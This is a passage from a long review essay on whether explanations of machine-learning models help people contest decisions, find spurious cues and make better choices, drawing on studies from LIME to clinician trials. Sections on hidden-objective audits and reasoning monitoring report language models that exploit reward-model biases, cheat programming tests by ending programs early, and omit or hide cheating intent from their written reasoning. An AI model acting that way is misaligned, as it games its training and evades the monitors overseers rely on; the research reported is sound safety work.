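Incorrect data are stronger evidence if correcting them would reverse the decision. To check this, applicants need to see all their data and try a limited number of changes in the model. Ana could then discover that changing her card figure would reverse the decision but changing her late payment wouldn't.

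Applicants could also submit facts that were not among the model's inputs, such as a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that having more information would not increase a lender's mistakes on average, provided the lender makes the best possible use of it. In practice, lenders rarely have a model that can use an unexpected document, so the applicant would have to persuade a person.

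All this would cost lenders money and might expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that the right to contest a decision means little without such evidence, and that a firm that can't support that right perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of this evidence, but the CJEU has not gone that far.

### What explanations can still do

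Defenders of explanations can accept most of these criticisms, because an explanation can be useful without proving that a decision was wrong. It can tell an applicant which facts to check and what to argue about. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves accept that a nearby error can be a starting point for a challenge, although a weak one, since most models make errors somewhere.

Many applicants will need help even with that. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites the objection that people need statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret algorithmic explanations correctly. But an applicant can take a notice to a debt adviser, a lawyer or a consumer group, who could do little with a bare refusal.

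Supervisors can also learn more from many notices than from one. A single notice that mentions an applicant's college proves little. But a supervisor who compares 10,000 notices might find that the same reason appears far more often for one group of borrowers than for others with similar finances, and could then ask the lender to justify the difference. Ana's lender could pass such a check and still leave her without useful advice. And if a lender's notices don't reflect what its model does, the supervisor will be comparing the wrong reasons.

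## Whether explanations reveal faults that nobody suspected

A notice with accurate reasons can help a borrower even if the lender learns nothing new about its model. For Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument to work, explanations must reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. In the medical and security cases, explanation methods mostly helped to identify a cue after a test had shown a problem, so it remains unclear whether an explanation alone could have revealed the problem.

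Whether an explanation reveals a fault depends largely on what the person reading it already knows. Confirming that a model uses a hospital's tag is easier than noticing the tag when nobody has mentioned one, and some of the best-known successes confirmed faults that people already suspected.

### Snow behind the wolf

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the method that fits a simple model around one case. To explain a decision about a photograph, LIME divides the photograph into patches, hides different combinations of them, and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a weighted sum to the results and shows the user the patches with the largest weights.

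To test whether explanations expose a bad model, the team deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used only 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course then looked at ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

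The explanations probably helped, but this was an easy case. The cue was visible and easy to name, and the two mistakes already pointed to it. No comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations, so some of the students might have identified the cue anyway.

A second experiment used cues that nobody had planted. Researchers often train text classifiers on a collection of old internet discussions, for instance to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The posts contain authors' names and header lines that help identify the subject in this collection but not elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a version with many of these features removed. The first classifier scored higher on the usual test (94.0% versus 88.6%) but lower on web pages about the two subjects (57.3% versus 69.0%).

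People recruited online, who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts, saw explanations of both classifiers side by side. Most picked the one that did better on the web pages, although the other had the higher test score. In a follow-up, similar volunteers went through the worse classifier's explanations and deleted words that looked irrelevant. Three rounds took about 11 minutes in total and made the classifier more accurate on the web pages, which the volunteers had never seen.

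This is better evidence than the husky example, because many researchers had published classifiers with this flaw without noticing it. Still, the volunteers were comparing two models and knew that one was worse, whereas a hospital usually has one model and no such hint.

### A source tag and a blue border

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found accidental cues in a public dataset. They studied two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both scored well at recognising horses.

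The team explained individual answers with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output among the pixels by passing it back through the layers. For the neural network, the largest shares fell on the horse and rider. For the Fisher-vector classifier, they fell on the lower left corner of some pictures, where a line of text named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this text.

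The team then tested the finding by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher-vector classifier's score for "horse" but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse".

People can't examine thousands of heatmaps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It works in four steps:

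1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in a class.
2. Measure how similar each heatmap is to the others.
3. Group similar heatmaps into clusters.
4. Have a person look at each cluster and decide whether it reflects a sensible way of recognising the class.

On the horse pictures, SpRAy separated four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The team already knew about the tag. But SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network that they had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square inputs, so software had filled in the borders of the pictures. In photographs of aeroplanes, the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's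 output.

The tag and the blue border are good evidence that explanations can reveal unsuspected faults. Nobody had planted either cue, and the test score didn't reveal them. But two examples can't show how often the method works, because nobody knows how many other cues the heatmaps missed. To measure that, researchers have to know in advance which cues the model uses.

### Planted cues and unwarned users

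In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted the cues and asked whether someone who didn't know about them could have found them. They used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. They added one of three cues to each: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted the tag onto the images of every child who had not reached puberty.

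Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that the model will use it, so the team measured this directly. They took images without the cue that the model had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how many moved into that class:

spurious score = images that move into the cue's class / images tested

They called a model spurious if this share was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. They could then check what each explanation method revealed about models known to be faulty or sound.

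Four of the methods used feature attribution. The team compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, and scored their visual similarity on a scale where unrelated images get about 0 and identical images get 1. For faulty models on hand X-rays with the tag, the four methods' average scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, so a user who already suspected the tag could have confirmed it by checking the map for an image that had one. For the blurred background, the averages were only 0.13 to 0.21.

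The maps also produced false alarms. When the team added the tag to dog photographs and made maps for normal models, which ignored the tag, the maps still resembled the ideal map for a faulty model. Their average similarity to it was between 0.73 and 0.81, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag. A user who saw the tag highlighted would have had little basis for judging whether the model was faulty. The gap was wider on the hand X-rays, but the normal models' maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61.

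TCAV, the concept-based method, tests only concepts that the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes when the team supplied them, but not the blur. It was also less prone to false alarms. But when the user supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist or particular finger joints, the results for faulty and sound models looked alike. The team also tried software that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. This software isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images they tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

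Influence methods, which rank training images, had a similar limitation. When the user asked about an image with a tag, more of the top-ranked training images had tags too. But the user had to choose a tagged image first and then notice what the results had in common.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

These measurements compare images and rankings, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and about a quarter had no familiarity with machine learning. Participants saw a dog-breed model's answers, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group, but not the other, about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

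| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The team concluded that none of the methods worked for people who had not been warned. A median of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital whose reviewers responded that way might well go ahead with the model. The median fell to 2 only among people who had both the concept-based explanations and a warning about what kind of thing to look for.

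A defender of explanations could point out that, in the same table, each kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 among people who had no warning, and that the differences were statistically significant. Attribution maps and concepts did not lower the sound model's rating, so they seem to have made people suspicious of the right model. Influential training images lowered both ratings equally, which looks more like general doubt.

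Both readings are consistent with the data because they set different standards. The team tested whether explanations would lead people to reject a faulty model, and the explanations mostly didn't. If an explanation only has to prompt further tests, a drop of one point may be useful. But the medians don't show whether anyone identified the cue, and a developer who hadn't identified it wouldn't know what to test or repair. The ratings also look noisy, since people who had a warning but no explanations rated the faulty model above the sound one.

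### Traces that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations contained more information than people managed to use. They replaced the human reader with a second machine-learning model and trained it to detect, from an explanation, whether the model being explained relied on a cue.

For each cue, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained the second model on explanations from 140 of these classifiers and tested it on explanations from the other 60. The score is the share of explanations that the second model sorts correctly, so 50% means it found no useful information.

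On simple computer-drawn shapes, every method did better than that. With attribution maps, the second model sorted 98.7% to 100% of cases correctly in a collection of three-dimensional scenes, depending on the cue, and 72% to 83% in a collection of flat shapes. Across the two collections, it sorted 68% to 89% correctly with influential training images and 57% to 74% with concepts.

Most surprisingly, in the three-dimensional scenes the second model correctly sorted at least 98% of the attribution maps for images that did not contain the cue and belonged to a class unconnected with it. A person would see nothing odd in these maps. Training on a cue apparently changes how a network handles unrelated images too.

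Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues had used. In one of their experiments with flat shapes, artificial attribution maps made of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, while perfect maps scored 1.000. This weakens any conclusion that rests on small differences in those measures, but it does not affect the ratings that the 200 participants gave.

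The result does not contradict the finding about people. But the paper's title overstates the result by saying that some explanations may detect unknown cues. The second model learned from 70 examples of models known to rely on the same cue it then had to detect, and a hospital worried about an unknown cue has no such examples. To show that the hidden traces are useful in practice, the team would have to train the second model on some cues and test it on different ones, and on photographs or scans instead of drawn shapes.

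### SpRAy on harder data

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gave SpRAy a harder test, in which it had to sort images by whether they contained a cue. Most of the datasets had only 1,000 images each, with a strong link between the cue and the label. In the hardest versions, only 20 images broke the link.

SpRAy grouped images almost perfectly when they were drawn squares and the cue was the brightness of the background. It did much worse as the cues became more complicated. In photographs of faces, the cue for smiling was the opacity of a watermark. SpRAy put 30 images into one of the rare groups, and only 20% of them belonged there. When the cue for blond hair was the person's gender, it produced no usable groups.

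Even the successes required a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings, plotted the results and drew the boundaries by eye. They also knew what the cue was, but an auditor looking for an unsuspected cue would not.

In two datasets, SpRAy grouped images by patterns other than the planted cue. On microscope images of tissue, it was supposed to separate images by a colour cast that came from the hospital, but it picked out a few with a black bar across part of the picture, all in the same class. On the faces, it often grouped images by background colour instead of gender. These counted as errors in the study because the groups did not match the planted cue, but they might have been useful discoveries for an auditor because nobody had planned either pattern. Delzer and Bender did not check whether the models relied on these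 patterns.

Heatmaps also have limits that better clustering can't remove. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, point out that a heatmap can miss a model's sensitivity to an object's size or colouring, and can't highlight something that is absent. They use counterfactual images instead. Software edits a picture until the model changes its answer, and an expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the software turns a blond woman into a blond man and the model no longer answers "blond", the expert can see that the model was using gender. Nobody has to name the cue beforehand, and the expert needs to know the subject of the pictures but not machine learning.

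The method then adds such pictures to the training data with their correct labels and retrains the model. In the reproducibility study, it gave the best average accuracy across groups in six of nine comparisons. On a real dataset of microscope images of rat ovaries, it raised that accuracy from 72.5% to 83.9%. It made no difference on one version of the tissue images, where a simpler method without explanations raised accuracy from 75.4% to 81.8%. The results probably make the method look better than it is, because Bender helped to develop it and a model trained on balanced data replaced the human expert.

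Networks can pick up some cues that people can't see in any picture. For example, they can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, which doctors generally can't. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for such cues. It ranks image regions by their influence on the tested model and compares that ranking with the one for a model trained to predict sex. If the two rankings agree more closely than they would for a model trained on balanced data, the tested model may be using sex as a shortcut. This method can expose a cue that people can't see, but only if someone has already thought to test for sex.

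### Proposing cues automatically

Perhaps a language model can suggest cues that people don't think of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses one to search for shortcuts in text classifiers. Its main example is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. Software then runs the code on the training data and keeps the patterns that correlate with a particular label, if the correlation also appears in a separate part of the data.

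A link between a pattern and a label in the data doesn't prove that the classifier uses the pattern, so another step tests this by editing the text. One language model removes the pattern while trying to keep the meaning, and a second checks the edit. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls by enough on average, the system counts the pattern as a shortcut. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

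The search produced ten patterns, including word overlap and negation, both of which researchers already knew about. BERT, an older language model trained for the task, relied on nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Neither classifier relied on the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it raised the odds of the label "contradiction" tenfold. In film reviews, the system tested 13 words or patterns that went with positive or negative labels and found that the classifier used none of them as a shortcut. An auditor who looked only at the data would have raised false alarms in all these cases.

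UNMASK doesn't need a human to name the cue, so it partly answers the complaint that tests find only what someone already suspects. It can miss shortcuts based on style or topic, which may be impossible to write as simple rules. Its main result was also a rediscovery of known shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which shortcuts they use, and the language model that proposed the patterns may have been trained on that work. On a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the system found words for six of the eight groups that the dataset tracks, such as religions, without access to the group labels, but it missed "male" and "female".

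UNMASK also falls between testing and explanation. It identifies possible cues from the data and confirms them by changing the input, without examining the classifier's internals, so it is closer to an automated stress test than to an explanation. But its findings are readable statements about what the classifier relies on, which is what many people want from an explanation.

### The hunt for a hidden objective

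A language model can have faults that are much harder to describe than a tag or a word. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind exercise in which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether auditors could find such a fault.

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

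Four teams who knew neither the objective nor the training method then investigated the model, and three uncovered the objective. They used sparse autoencoders to examine its internal activity, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and searched the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find it.

This test is more realistic than the husky one because the auditors had to work out for themselves what was wrong. It shows that access to more than a model's answers can help a lot. It is weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which included documents describing the supposed biases. If a hidden objective emerged by accident, there might be no such documents. The teams also knew they were taking part in an auditing exercise, so they had reason to keep looking.

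Later audits replaced the human teams with AI agents, so researchers could repeat the search many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same model to an agent with interpretability tools. The agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When the researchers combined findings from many parallel investigations, the figure rose to 42%.

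*AuditBench* (2026) extended this to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, which the models don't disclose when asked. Interpretability tools helped in some cases, but the auditing agent did best with tools that generated many varied questions for the model and analysed its answers. Tools that worked well in separate tests often failed to improve the agent's results. The outcome also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

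These exercises test explanation methods more fairly than a single success story does, because the researchers know which faults are there and can count the ones a method misses. So far, the results favour combining methods over using interpretability alone. However, all of the faults were planted, and a method that does badly on them might do better or worse on faults that arise in ordinary training.

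### Reading a model's reasoning

An auditor can also read a language model's written reasoning. The clearest case of this revealing an unexpected fault is in OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025). A second model read the reasoning of a model in training and found tricks for passing programming tests without solving the problem, such as ending the program before the tests could run. The second model had been told to look for cheating, so someone had already suspected it, but not these particular tricks.

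Written reasoning can also leave out the cue that decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a note giving the supposed answer, and looked at the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. An auditor who relied on the reasoning would have missed the cue in most of these cases.

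Training can make this worse. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

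When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and kept cheating. So a shortcut mentioned in a model's reasoning is useful evidence of a fault, but finding no mention of one is weak evidence that the model is sound. That evidence is even weaker if developers have trained the model to produce reasoning that looks good.

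### What interpretability researchers now claim

A model's internal activity might be harder to disguise than its written reasoning, and in 2025 Amodei hoped for a scan that would reveal most problems. On 3 December 2026, in "Interpretability team priorities update", Jack Lindsey announced that the interpretability team at Amodei's company, Anthropic, was moving away from trying to fully explain neural networks. It would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months.

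According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into ordinary text is more feasible, and tools that do this are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This judgement carries some weight because the team has an interest in the method's success.

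Neel Nanda, who leads similar work at Google DeepMind, made the sceptical case a year and a half earlier in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that current tools give only an approximate picture and leave part of a model's activity unexplained. An auditor who finds no sign of deception therefore can't tell whether the model is honest or the tools missed something. A more capable model might also learn to reason in ways the tools don't detect.

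Some of the difficulty lies in the features that the tools identify. Lee and colleagues list three common problems: changing a feature often affects behaviour unrelated to its supposed meaning, the same change can have different effects on similar inputs, and several features may seem to control one behaviour. Nanda's team had also reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests. But a probe has to be trained on examples of what it detects, so it is little help against a fault that nobody has thought of.

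Nanda would still use interpretability alongside tests of behaviour, because he thinks that those tests also have serious weaknesses. Using both catches more faults if the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose tests miss one dangerous fault in ten and an internal check misses half. If the misses are independent, only one fault in 20 gets past both. If the internal check also misses every fault that the tests miss, adding it gains nothing. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

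### A decisive test

None of these studies settles whether explanations reveal unsuspected faults often enough to justify requiring explanations. The reports of naturally occurring faults don't count the faults that explanations missed, and the controlled experiments used planted cues, drawn shapes or people with little at stake. A better experiment could test for naturally occurring faults under controlled conditions.

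One group of researchers would prepare perhaps 100 models for realistic tasks, some with faults and some without. The faults should range from visible tags to diffuse cues like a blurred background, and the researchers should alter the input to confirm that each faulty model relies on its cue. They should also include models with naturally occurring faults that people discovered only after release, as long as the auditors had not heard of those faults.

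Engineers, along with doctors or fraud specialists, would then audit the models without knowing anything about the faults. Half of the auditors would get explanations, and the other half would get the same data, time and money to spend on external validation, stress tests and automated searches. Most of the research leaves out this comparison, even though explanations that help auditors more than a score alone may still help less than an extra week of testing.

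The auditors should have to name the fault and predict inputs on which the model will fail, and the researchers would then check those predictions. The test should include sound models because false alarms can outnumber correct ones. If ten of the 100 models are faulty, and a method flags 80% of the faulty ones but 30% of the sound ones, it will raise eight correct alarms and 27 false ones.

The experiment also has to be large. If auditors with explanations found 12 of 20 faults and the testing group found 8, the difference could easily be due to chance. Supporters of mandatory explanation would need a clear and repeatable advantage, especially on faults that the testing group missed. If the testing group found nearly all the faults that the explanation group did, plus others, supporters would have to base their argument on people's right to reasons instead.

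## Whether explanations help people make better decisions

Many rules depend on doctors to catch a model's mistakes, but a doctor on a ward has only a few minutes to review an output, whereas an auditor can spend weeks on one model. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Such rules are based on the assumption that people who see why a model gave an answer will notice when the answer is wrong.

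To test whether explanations help people make better decisions, researchers have to give some people advice with an explanation and others similar advice without one. Many studies compare explained advice with no advice, which mostly measures the value of the advice.

### Clinicians and a model that judged by age

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) compared diagnoses made with and without explanations of a model's predictions. The study included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They diagnosed two patients without the model and six with its predictions. Half of the clinicians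 also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas that the model had relied on.

For three of the six patients, the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, so a clinician could in principle have noticed the bias.

| Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% | Standard model | Biased model |
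|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | +2.9 points | −11.3 points |
| Predictions and heatmaps | +4.4 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, about a fifth, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. Heatmaps might therefore recover more than half of the loss, but the trial gives no good evidence that they recover any of it. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, and might have become suspicious after seeing 30 heatmaps that highlighted the bones and not the lungs.

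Wrong advice can sway people much more than this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

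Estimates of over-reliance also depend on who decides the right answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants appeared to accept wrong advice in 15.6% of judgements when the researchers used a dataset's original labels. The figure fell to 11.4% when they left out ambiguous images, and to 7.8% when they also replaced the labels with an independent radiologist's. Some of the apparent over-reliance may therefore have been reasonable agreement on hard cases.

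### Reasons in prose

A language model can set out its reasoning in sentences, which ought to be easier for a doctor to check than a heatmap.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations from GPT-4 helped 101 US radiologists make correct diagnoses. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. GPT-4 gave the others a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

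This is the best result for explanations among the medical trials here, but part of it may come from better advice. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. On cases where the advice was equally good or bad in every format, participants' accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues note that this comparison excludes cases where the advice could matter most. In a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, accuracy was still higher with the reasoning.

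Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures on wrong advice don't clearly support that. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of those given alone. They did worse with the list of five diagnoses, adopting the top one in 63% to 80% of cases when it was wrong.

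Training doctors to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which trained doctors could consult a language model if they wished. Some received advice with errors and others without. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which announces a talk about this research, says confident but wrong diagnoses lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. However, it describes the comparison group as doctors without AI rather than doctors given error-free advice, so it's unclear exactly what the 14 points measure.

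### Apartment prices and beer reviews

Medical experiments are expensive, so researchers have run the largest ones on everyday tasks with members of the public.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

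People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. Both groups would have done better by copying the model.

The study also included a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. Participants who could see the model's weights, including the one for bathrooms, corrected the estimate less than participants who couldn't. A repeat of the study with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average gave the same result.

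This is a problem for supporters of readable models, because the explanation was faithful, since the weights people saw were the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people had too much information to take in, and may not have noticed the odd layout because they were busy with the weights. Two later experiments fit that account. When people estimated the prices before they saw the model, those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the gap between the transparent model and the black box almost disappeared.

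In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked whether explanations help a person and a model together do better than either alone. In earlier studies the model was usually far more accurate than the people, so participants could improve just by agreeing with it more often. Bansal and colleagues instead chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as an average person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test.

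On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%, beating both. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model resulted in 88% accuracy. On all three tasks, explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy.

Averaging hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This can happen because a competent writer or a language model can make a case for a wrong answer. No software could produce decent explanations for the logic questions, so the researchers wrote a short supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones.

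### Pooled results and evidence from finance

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories, so the result depends less on any one task or sample. Explained advice raised performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with unexplained advice. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the second gain is less than one point.

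Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from unclear randomisation. The gain from explanations was 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals all had effects close to zero.

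Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report a more favourable result. They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The gains over unaided people were larger in experiments where the AI provided explanations. But this comparison is between different experiments, so those with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks, and the team calls the analysis exploratory.

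The same project found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis of mostly older systems, had put the shortfall at 0.23. Combining the two tended to help when the people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. Most of the changes a user makes to an accurate model's answers will therefore be mistakes.

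Lending seems to follow the same pattern. Bansal and colleagues summarise an experiment on predicting loan defaults, on a scale where unaided people score 0 and the model alone scores 1. People who had the model's predictions with explanations scored 0.68, so they did much better than unaided people but would have done better still by accepting the model's predictions unchanged. Haag also cites an investment experiment by Bauer and colleagues, in which explanations changed how people weighed the information and sometimes made their decisions worse. These experiments differ from the work of a credit officer who knows the local employers and can phone the applicant.

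### Trust and judgement, worked through

An explanation can raise people's trust in a model, or it can improve their ability to tell its good advice from its bad. Data from a study of dermatologists show the difference.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers questions with citations, and tested it in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then read CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

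The decisions that matter here are those where the doctor and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to CORA's answer | Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| At least one source seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

Doctors were more willing to change their answers when a source seemed supportive, whether or not CORA was right. They accepted good advice 43 percentage points more often and bad advice 57 points more often.

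Whether that helps depends on how often the model is right. At the rates in the table, if CORA is right in 80 of 100 such disagreements, doctors who see no support would give 46 correct answers, and doctors who see support would give 68. If CORA is right in only 50, the figures are 63 and 56, so the apparent support does harm. It increases the number of correct answers only when CORA is right in more than about 57 of the 100.

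Now suppose an explanation raised acceptance of good advice to 77% but left acceptance of bad advice at 8%. Doctors would get 80 right if CORA is right 80 times, and 84 right if it is right 50 times. They would do better with either a good model or a poor one, because the explanation would have improved their judgement as well as their trust.

The real citations helped a little with judgement. In these disagreements, doctors saw support for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. This evidence is limited because there were only 48 wrong answers and the support was not assigned at random. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more favourably.

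The study's counts also imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, more often than the doctors were with its help, so they would have scored higher by copying every answer. That is a reason to trust CORA on similar questions, but trusting it gives no protection on a kind of question where it does badly and nobody knows it yet.

### What makes an answer cheap to check

Checking explanations takes time, and most of it is spent on advice that was already right. Suppose a model is wrong about five scans in every 100, and checking each explanation takes one minute. A radiologist who checks them all spends at least 20 minutes for each error she catches. Under pressure, it's tempting to accept an explanation that sounds reasonable at a glance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research that people defer to an AI more as its answers become harder to verify.

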